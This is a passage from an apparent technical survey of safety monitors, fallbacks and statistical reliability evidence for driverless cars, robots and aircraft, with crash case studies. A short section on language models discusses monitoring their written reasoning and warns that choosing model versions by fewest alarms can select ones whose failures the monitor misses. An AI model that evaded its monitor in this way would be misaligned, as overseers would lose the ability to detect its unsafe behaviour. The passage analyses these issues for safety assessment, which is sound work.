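Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 unsuccessful runs that used their monitor. The fallback had activated in all 30. Late or missing detection contributed to nine of the failures. Detection was in time in the other 21, so a better detector alone could have saved at most nine runs. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of the 30 failures. Slowing down in lane probably does little to help a car that has to cross traffic to reach a checkpoint before its fuel budget runs out.

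The detection rate was a misleading guide to the best setting, because the setting with the highest detection rate had the lowest success rate. When the monitor looked only one step ahead, it detected 97% of the faults, but the success rate was 52%. When it looked eight steps ahead, it detected 75% and the success rate was 73%. Looking one step ahead, the monitor detected a fault only when it was nearly too late to correct, and the fallback activated three times as often.

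In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor for a walking humanoid robot around its fallback, a separate balancing controller. The monitor estimates whether this controller could still steady the robot from its present state. If that becomes doubtful, or if the state is too unfamiliar to judge, the balancing controller takes over. The researchers ran 4,096 simulated trials for each maximum length of push. They also tested a degraded walking controller with heavy sensor noise and interruptions.

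| Walking controller | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.3 seconds | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | none | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.3 seconds | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

With the healthy controller, the monitor predicted every fall, but the number of falls dropped by only slightly more than a quarter. Under the hardest pushes, the torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a high-confidence prediction of failure. By the time of such a prediction, the robot is very unlikely to regain its balance, but it might have time to soften the fall. Feng and colleagues suggest a further fallback to do this but did not test it.

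The monitor helped much more when the controller was degraded than when the robot was pushed hard, probably because bad commands destabilise a robot gradually, whereas a hard push can put it beyond recovery at once. However, the balancing controller took over in more than nine out of ten trials, so the robot fell less often largely because it stopped walking. All these rates come from simulation, as the results on the physical robot are demonstrations without a failure count.

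### When the primary learns and the monitor does not

All these measurements apply to one version of the primary. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested how an unchanged monitor performs when the primary receives more training. The primary was a neural network that learned to drive in CARLA by trial and error. The monitor, which used no machine learning, measured the distance and speed of objects ahead with a lidar and braked when a collision was near.

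They saved the network at five stages of training, C1 to C5, and tested each on the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random variations. Each network first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The simulator then replayed the same drive with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Earlier alarms counted as false and had no effect. This design shows exactly which crashes the monitor would have prevented, but it leaves out any crashes that unnecessary braking might cause.

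C5 was the safest network when driving alone, and C2 the second safest overall. With the monitor, C2 was the safer of the two at every traffic level:

| Traffic | Crashes per km, network alone (C2 → C5) | Monitor's coverage (C2 → C5) | Crashes per km with monitor (C2 → C5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
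| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

This happens because the networks cause different kinds of crash. With the monitor on, the only crashes left are those it cannot stop. With twice the vehicles, C2 caused 0.52 crashes per kilometre that the monitor could stop and 0.17 that it could not, compared with 0.31 and 0.20 for C5. Further training had removed many crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, but crashes that it could not prevent became more frequent.

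A fall in coverage means the vehicle is less safe only if the network starts to cause more crashes that the monitor cannot stop. This could happen because a network that no longer crashes early drives further along each route and meets situations that its predecessor never reached. In the earlier example, by contrast, coverage fell when the obstacle detector received more training on fog images, but the system's pfd stayed the same.

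Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. Their networks crashed every one to three and a half kilometres, far too often for road use, and all five came from one course of training. The difference in normal traffic is too small to be strong evidence. Training also made the vehicle safer overall, since every later version crashed less often with the monitor than C1 did. But the experiment refutes the assumption that a better primary always makes a monitored system safer.

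Later work on language models suggests that training can make a monitor more or less effective. In these systems, the monitor is often another model that reads the primary model's written reasoning and predicts whether its answer will be unsafe. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training on tasks with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, but that this depends strongly on the training data.

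*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trained a model to make its reasoning easier to monitor. In one example about mixing bleach and ammonia, a monitor that read only the beginning of the reasoning correctly predicted whether the answer would be safe in 9 of 33 cases before the training and 31 of 35 afterwards. The number of unsafe answers stayed at five. The example shows that a monitor's accuracy can change greatly while the primary's failure rate hardly changes. It is weaker evidence that the monitor was good, because always predicting a safe answer would have been right in 30 of the 35 cases.

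Developers can also weaken a monitor by using its alarms to choose between versions of the primary. If they keep the version with the fewest alarms, they may select one whose failures the monitor cannot detect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this risk but predicts that the effect will be minor in practice. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training a controller on the monitor's alarms would further reduce the monitor's coverage.

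Engineers therefore have to remeasure coverage every time they update the primary. Multiplying C5's crash rate by the share of crashes that the monitor missed with C2 gives an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre. The measured rate was 0.174, so using the old coverage would have underestimated it by 39%. Engineers also have to remeasure the false alarm rate, since it doubled between C1 and C5 in the two settings with extra vehicles.

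Repeating the measurement of a monitor's coverage also becomes harder as the primary improves, because coverage can only be estimated from the primary's failures. The 31 failures in Yang and Wang's study gave an interval about 20 percentage points wide. If a better detector had failed only three times in the same drives and the monitor had caught all three, the 95% interval for the monitor's coverage would run from 29% to 100%.

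## Statistical testing and how much evidence a claim needs

In statistical testing, engineers run the finished system, safeguards included, on demands drawn at random from its operational profile. They don't need to know anything about coverage, covariance or the voter, because the test result already reflects their effects. Even if the system never fails during the test, the length of the test puts an upper limit on its plausible failure rate.

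### The rule of three

If the braking system has a pfd of $p$ and the demands are independent, it handles $n$ of them in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. When that probability is below 5%, a run without failures would have taken unusual luck, so the tester rejects that value of $p$. The borderline value satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

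because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. So $n$ demands without a failure support a pfd below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. The last column below assumes one demand per 50 hours of driving, as before, and 1,000 test cars that never stop.

| Claimed pfd | Failure-free demands needed | Hours of driving | Time for 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 150,000 | 6 days |
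| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 1.5 million | 2 months |
| 0.00000001 | 300 million | 15 billion | 1,700 years |

One failure during the test raises the factor from 3 to 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3. A claim of 0.0001 then requires about 47,000 demands with one failure, or 63,000 with two.

The test also rejects many systems that meet the claim. A system with a pfd of 0.00005, half the claimed value, completes 30,000 demands without failure only 22% of the time. A system needs a pfd of about 0.0000035, nearly thirty times lower than the claimed value, to have a 90% chance of passing.

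The 95% is not the probability that the claim is true. It means that a system too poor for the claim would pass at most one time in twenty. How far to believe the claim after a pass also depends on what one believed before. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated this for an observer who starts with no opinion at all. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the next $t$ hours will also be free of failures is

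$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A thousand good hours therefore give an even chance of a thousand more, but only a 9% chance of ten thousand more.

### Why very high reliability is out of reach

A limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is reasonable for a critical aircraft system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if one system on each of 1,000 aircraft just meets it, the fleet still has about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure within 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But nobody can confirm by testing that a system meets this limit. An observer with no prior opinion would have to see a billion hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of running another billion hours without one.

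Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

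Removing faults during testing does not shorten the testing time enough. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures appear first, so each later fix reduces the failure rate by less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

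Systems that act rarely are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time to the first failure drops to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten inputs a second, but emergency braking does act rarely. If one computer simulates a demand in ten seconds, 1,000 computers can simulate 300 million demands in 35 days. Such a test is affordable, but its result applies only to the simulator. Separate evidence has to show that simulated snow causes the same failures as real snow, with enough accuracy to detect differences that affect one demand in 100 million.

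Neither paper says that highly reliable software cannot exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in 1990. People knew this from many copies in long use, and the trouble is knowing it beforehand. They went through the other evidence that an assessor might add to testing and found each kind too weak:

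- A good record of earlier projects helps little. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, an observer without prior opinions gives the next project a success probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is only 92% after ten successes.
- A proof is only as good as the formal description of the product and its surroundings.
- Diverse versions fail together to an unknown degree, and measuring that degree leads back to the same long test.

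Combining these sources gives more confidence than any one of them, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. The simplest form of the formula for an observer with prior opinions shows why. Someone who expects a median of $b$ hours before the first failure will raise that median to $b + t_0$ hours after testing for $t_0$ hours without a failure. To reach a median of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, this person must have started with a median of 999,000 hours.

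According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest safety level, but also acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### How many miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied these methods to self-driving cars by treating each mile as a demand. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night. Because real cars crash, Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to estimate the failure rate when crashes occur.

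| What the miles have to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it truly is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance of failing to detect the improvement. Accepting a 50% chance would reduce the required distance from 11 billion miles to 5 billion.

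Google's cars had covered 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo (2026), the company that grew out of Google's project, reported more than 220 million fully autonomous miles up to the end of March 2026, and it gave a total of 270 million that September. That total exceeds every figure in the table for injuries and crashes, so those rates can now be compared statistically. For deaths, it is about a fortieth of the distance in the last row. The 275 million miles in the first row are enough only if there are no fatal crashes, and one fatal crash would raise the requirement to 435 million.

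Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that developers could not drive enough miles before release, still stands. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) describes Waymo's 271 million miles as driverless, so the cars covered them after someone had already decided to let them drive alone. The profile also matters, because all these miles are on urban roads mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), whereas the human death rate in the table covers every kind of road in the country.

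### Testing two channels and multiplying

Redundancy seems to reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the car has a camera channel and a radar channel and brakes if either reports an obstacle. Engineers test each channel to a pfd of 0.0001 and multiply the results to get 0.00000001. They can use the same 30,000 demands for both channels, 10,000 times fewer than they would need to test the combined system directly.

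Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities leaves out the covariance between their failures, and the test provides very little evidence about that covariance. After 30,000 demands without any failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0001 on the probability of coincident failure, the same as for either channel alone. Two channels that miss exactly the same one in 10,000 obstacles would pass the test as easily as two independent ones.

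Butler and Finelli show how much can depend on this. Three versions of a control program each fail once in a million executions, and the system runs them once a second and takes a vote. If failures are independent, the system fails with probability 0.00000001 in an hour. Otherwise, the probability could be anything from zero to about 0.01. (The true upper limit is nearer 0.005, because every failure of the vote uses up failures of two versions.)

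A long test can also mislead. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and coincident failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would show no coincident failure 92% of the time. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions were independent would claim a failure rate of 0.00000003 per hour, more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence for such systems but never confirm it.

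A more careful version of the argument asks only for approximate independence. It claims that the channels fail together at most $c$ times as often as independent ones would:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le c\,p_A\,p_B$$

With $c = 10$, two channels at 0.0001 would give 0.0000001, which is still impressive, but someone has to establish $c$. The inequality means that when channel A has failed, channel B fails with probability at most $c\,p_B = 0.001$. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3,000 failures of A that B handled correctly. A fails once in 10,000 demands, so collecting these failures takes 30 million demands. Although the weaker assumption is easier to believe, testing it therefore takes as many demands as directly testing the whole system to 0.0000001.

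A small $c$ is also less plausible for good channels than for poor ones. Suppose both channels fail only on the same set of hard demands, which make up a share $h$ of all demands, and each channel fails independently on a fraction $q$ of them. Then $p = hq$, and both fail on $hq^2 = p^2/h$ of demands, so $c = 1/h$. In the earlier example with 5% hard demands, $c$ is 20. If 0.1% of demands are hard and each channel fails on a tenth of those, each pfd is 0.0001, $c$ is 1,000, and the channels fail together on 0.00001 of demands. Developers who improve both channels by eliminating whole categories of hard demand reduce $h$ and so increase $c$.

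To bound coincident failures, engineers have to run both channels on the same demands and check each output against a reference that shares neither channel's weaknesses, such as obstacles placed on a test track or careful human labelling. Comparing the channels with each other is easy and finds many single failures, since at least one channel must be wrong when they disagree. But it cannot detect a coincident miss, because if both channels miss a pedestrian, both report an empty road.

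Testing can concentrate on conditions that engineers already suspect. If heavy snow accounts for 0.1% of demands, 300 demands in snow without a coincident failure limit the probability of coincident failure in snow to about 0.01, and so limit snow's contribution to the overall probability to 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. The other 99.9% of demands still need their own bound, and only an argument about the design, such as the one based on a possibly perfect channel, could give a much lower bound than testing does.

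### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know something about a system from its design and test reports, but not enough to justify a full probability distribution for its probability of failure on demand (pfd). In conservative Bayesian inference, they make one or two statements about the pfd that they are prepared to defend, and the analysis uses the least favourable distribution that fits those statements.

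Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives a simple case. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 0.0000001 per flight, as their safety analysis claims, and the other 10% turn out much worse, at 0.01. Someone who boards a new model without further information accepts a risk of up to

$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 0.001$$

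This is ten thousand times the certified figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. Making the safety analysis ten times stricter would barely lower the result unless it also reduced that doubt.

Safe operation does reduce it. A model with an accident probability of 0.01 would almost certainly have crashed within 1,000 flights. An assessor who doesn't know how bad the bad models are must consider others, though. A model with accident probability $q$ survives $n$ flights and then crashes on the next with probability $q(1-q)^n$. This is greatest when $q$ is about $1/n$, because a much worse model would already have crashed and a much better one is unlikely to crash next time. At that point it equals about $1/(en)$, where $e$ is 2.718. Placing all the doubt $d$ there, and all the remaining confidence exactly at the claimed value $y$, gives a worst-case probability of an accident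 on the next flight of roughly

$$y + \frac{d}{(1-d)\,e\,n}$$

With $d = 0.1$, the second term is about $0.04/n$:

| Flights without an accident | Worst-case accident probability on the next flight |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00004 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000014 |

After about 400,000 flights, the figure falls to twice the original claim. Testing to the claimed level without the prior belief would take 30 million flights, so the belief greatly reduces the testing needed. However, the figure can never fall below $y$, so flights without accidents can remove doubt about the claim but cannot support a better one within this method.

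Early flights carry most of the risk, so Strigini recommends backup claims for them. If the assessor is sure that the accident probability is below 0.0001 even if the main claim is wrong, the risk on the first flight is at most about 0.00001. The backup claim stops mattering after about 10,000 flights, when the experience alone makes an accident probability above 0.0001 unlikely. The calculation justifies regulators' preference for such secondary arguments, which would be superfluous if the main claim were certain.

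The 90% figure is the weak point. It may come from a record of how often similar claims turned out true, but such a record supports the figure only if it is long and the new system resembles the old ones.

### Dividing up the input space

All the methods so far treat the system as a closed box and learn one thing from each demand, whether the system failed. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to learn more from each labelled image by also testing the classifier on small variations of it. They estimate the probability that the next random input is misclassified, which is the pfd of a classifier, in four steps:

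1. They divide the input space into cells. Each cell is smaller than the shortest distance between two known examples with different labels, so that one correct label should apply throughout the cell.
2. They estimate how likely the next input is to fall into each cell. For this they smooth the collected data into a continuous distribution, which serves as the operational profile.
3. They draw random points within each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. If a cell contains examples with different labels, they assume that the classifier always fails there.
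4. They multiply each cell's failure probability $\lambda_i$ by its share of the profile $\text{Op}_i$ and add up the results:

$$\lambda = \sum_i \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

This is the same weighted sum as in Scheerer's sensitivity model, with tiny regions of the input space in place of conditions such as "dark and blurred". An example with points on a square had 62,500 cells. The plain average of their failure probabilities was 0.30%, and weighting by the profile raised it to 0.49%, so the classifier was worse where inputs were common.

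Dong and colleagues report the classifier's ordinary test error too, and the comparison is not flattering:

| Two-dimensional dataset | Error on test data | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

If the test points follow the profile, the method is too optimistic in all three cases, and by almost a factor of ten for the sparse data. The likely reason is that in empty cells, which contain no labelled example, the method takes the classifier's own majority answer as the correct label. A classifier that is wrong throughout an empty cell is therefore scored as entirely correct there. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which is consistent with the larger gap. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the correct label of an empty cell is hard to determine, and state that they assume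 the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.

The published upper confidence bounds are of little help. For the main example, the bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. The paper's formula gives 0.88% with the printed variance, which is still less than half of the test error. The printed bound fits the formula only if the variance column lists standard deviations.

Images need further approximations. Splitting each pixel's range in two would produce about $10^{236}$ cells for images of 28 by 28 pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress the images into a few features, estimate the profile for those features, and test only a random sample of cells. The confidence bound accounts for the uncertainty from sampling cells, but not for errors in the profile or in the cells' failure probabilities.

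The method helps find where a classifier's failures matter most and, unlike a plain accuracy figure, makes every assumption explicit. It provides weaker evidence for a small pfd than the rule of three does, because it counts untested regions as tested.

### What breaks the inference

Every calculation above assumes that the test demands come from the same distribution as the demands in use. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, warn that well-meaning developers can break this assumption by adding difficult cases to the data when a measured error is too high, then measuring again. The data then no longer match the intended use.

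If the change in profile is known, its effect on the claim is limited. In the earlier example, a taxi firm meets half its demands at night instead of a tenth. No kind of demand is then more than five times as common as in the test, so 30,000 failure-free demands still support a pfd of 5 × 0.0001 = 0.0005. If the change is unknown, the bound becomes $3/n$ plus the total variation distance between the two profiles. To keep a claim near 0.0001, an engineer would have to know that no event's frequency differs between the profiles by more than about one in 10,000 demands, and nobody knows a road profile that well. Drift causes the same problem later on, since demands from before a change in conditions may be weak evidence about those after it.

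An update to the model is worse, because it can change the failure set. Kaindl and Kramer note that the statistical approach in IEC 61508 applies only if the software has not changed at all, and retraining may change every weight in a network. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day meets 200 demands a day, so it takes five months to reach 30,000. If the company updates the detector every month, no version meets more than 6,000 demands, which support a pfd of 0.0005 at best.

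Conservative inference could carry some evidence over from one version to the next. If an assessor is 90% sure that the updated system still has a pfd of at most 0.0001, 400 failure-free demands reduce the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand to 0.0002. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, eight successful updates out of eight would justify that 90% confidence. But this requires knowing that all eight succeeded, and showing that by testing takes 30,000 demands per update.

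Unnoticed failures also weaken the result. If the records contain only a share $s$ of all failures, $n$ demands with no recorded failures support a pfd of $3/(sn)$ instead of $3/n$. For example, if nine failures in ten go unnoticed because the car did not hit anything, 30,000 demands with no recorded failures support a pfd of 0.001 instead of 0.0001. The value of $s$ is unknown unless someone has independently checked a sample of the demands.

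The operational profile no longer applies when an attacker chooses the inputs. A pfd of 0.0001 means that random demands rarely fall into the failure set, but an attacker who has found one input in that set can present it every time. The cell method has the same limitation, because it measures the fraction of a cell that the classifier gets wrong. If that fraction is one in a million, random sampling will probably miss the errors, but an attacker can search for them and needs to find only one.

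## What deployed systems have shown

Statistical tests rely on an estimated operational profile, whereas deployed systems operate under the real one. Accident investigations can show step by step how a safeguard failed, but not how often such failures happen. Fleet statistics count failures over millions of miles but rarely show which part of the system caused a failure or prevented one.

### A delayed brake and a distracted operator

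On 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car with an automated driving system that Uber was developing hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

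The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point, called action suppression, to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. Nothing alerted the operator during the delay. After the delay, braking within the permitted limit could no longer prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

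In the event tree, the delay lowers both the false alarm rate and the detection coverage. If the vehicle had braked at the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared as soon as the system recognised the emergency, and the brakes had reached full force at once, the impact speed would have fallen from 39 mph to below 20 mph.

The operator, who was the fallback, had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down again from six seconds to one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that seldom requires them to intervene. A human fallback's probability of failure therefore depends on the primary system, and may rise as the primary becomes more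 reliable.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 (85%) and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This is unusually direct evidence about a single safeguard, but the 85% does not estimate coverage across all demands, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and all 20 variations came from one crash.

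### A fallback that caused further injury

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from investigators' reports.

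The car's fallback was designed to bring it to a stable stop by pulling over. Its collision detector registered the impact but mistook it for a side impact, and the car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. The car was already moving by the time remote staff connected.

The event tree treats a system failure as equally severe whether the fallback failed or never acted. Here the fallback added to the harm, so a model of this system would need a separate outcome with its own severity. The case also shows that detecting a failure may not be enough if the response depends on the type of failure. For example, a monitor that detects every collision but triggers a harmful response to 5% of them has a coverage of 1, but the fallback still fails at least 5% of the time.

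The primary and the fallback also shared a weakness. The car's body partly hid the pedestrian from its lidars, which contributed to the car misjudging the situation before and after the impact. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not track them. A separate safeguard detected abnormal wheel movement and stopped the car, without having to recognise that a person was underneath. Without this safeguard, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

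Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), which closed the US road safety regulator's investigation, Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. But stopping in the road can also be unsafe, and Cruise's cars had already caused friction with the city by obstructing traffic and emergency crews.

### Many cars, one fallback

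Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog.

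In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55.

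*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

A fallback that works well for one car can fail when many cars need it at once. Suppose 800 cars share 30 remote workers, and each request takes a worker one minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once an hour, independently of the others. About 13 workers are busy on average, and fewer than one request in 10,000 has to wait.

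Now suppose that in a power cut each car needs help again after ten minutes of driving. The workers can answer only 30 requests a minute, so they take nearly 27 minutes to help all 800 cars once. In that time, each car drives for 10 minutes, gets help for one minute and waits for about 16. At any moment, about 470 cars are stopped and waiting for help. Doubling the staff would still leave an average wait of more than two minutes. Even with the original staff, the queue would almost disappear if each car needed help only every half hour.

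An engineer who measured this fallback on ordinary days would find a failure probability close to zero. A yearly average would also hide the problem, because a city can cope with one stopped car a day much more easily than with 1,593 stops in 11 hours. The event tree describes one demand on one car, so its fallback terms have to be conditional on how many other cars need help at the same time.

Some of the requests may also have been false alarms, sent only to confirm a plan that was already correct. Any failure resulting from such a request belongs in the event tree's false-alarm branch. Waymo has since started sending its cars information about regional power outages, which reduces the number of requests. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

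The same event can increase demand for a fallback and weaken it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, though Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Recoveries can also depend on each other. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one might first require moving another.

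Testing each car's software separately would probably not have revealed the problem. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

### Driverless fleets compared with human drivers

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published figures. The intervals are recalculations that treat the human rate as exact.

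| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Other comparisons with human drivers found similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with human-driven cars that had modern driver assistance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covered 56.7 million miles and found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types. *Where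 ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an analysis by Teoh and colleagues that found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes.

These intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crash counts. The human benchmark is also uncertain. Waymo raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. That estimate is national and may not fit the cities where Waymo operates. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

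The percentages also depend on the city. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five areas, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, and neither figure can be assumed to apply in a new city.

Driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. In federal crash reports from several operators, Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, or 44% when the car was occupied, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. If the same ratio between occupied and all driverless cars applied to Waymo's whole record, the reduction for an always-occupied fleet would be nearer 72%, or about 59% if the underreporting correction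 were also removed. This adjustment is rough, since trips with passengers may also differ in route, time and speed.

The figure for serious injuries is the most fragile because it depends on three crashes. Waymo confirms these cases from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. Waymo's advantage in injury crashes looks large enough to remain after all these corrections, though its exact size is uncertain. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to support a comparable claim about deaths.

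### From a fleet total to a single safeguard

A low crash rate does not show that the monitor or the fallback works well. In the earlier event tree, a detector with a pfd of 0.01, together with its monitor and fallback, gave a system pfd of 0.00244, the same as a detector with a pfd of 0.00244 and no safeguards. A real fleet's crash rate also depends on its maps, speeds and choice of roads.

Dividing the total by crash type narrows the possible explanations slightly. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind about eight times as often as driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead, and no monitor on a driverless car can make the driver behind it brake. But the breakdown does not show whether the intersection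 result comes from better detection, a good monitor or more cautious driving.

The total also leaves out failures that are not crashes, such as a car blocking an ambulance without touching anything, so the power cut hardly affects the table above.

To isolate a safeguard's contribution, an operator would have to record each time it acted and estimate what would have happened without it. This is unusually easy for automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft, which the US Air Force introduced on the F-16 in 2014. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control.

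The system is structured as a Simplex architecture, with the pilot as the primary controller. It has no learned components, as engineers wrote the flight model and the recovery manoeuvre by hand. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft went into a dive and would almost certainly have crashed if the system had not recovered it.

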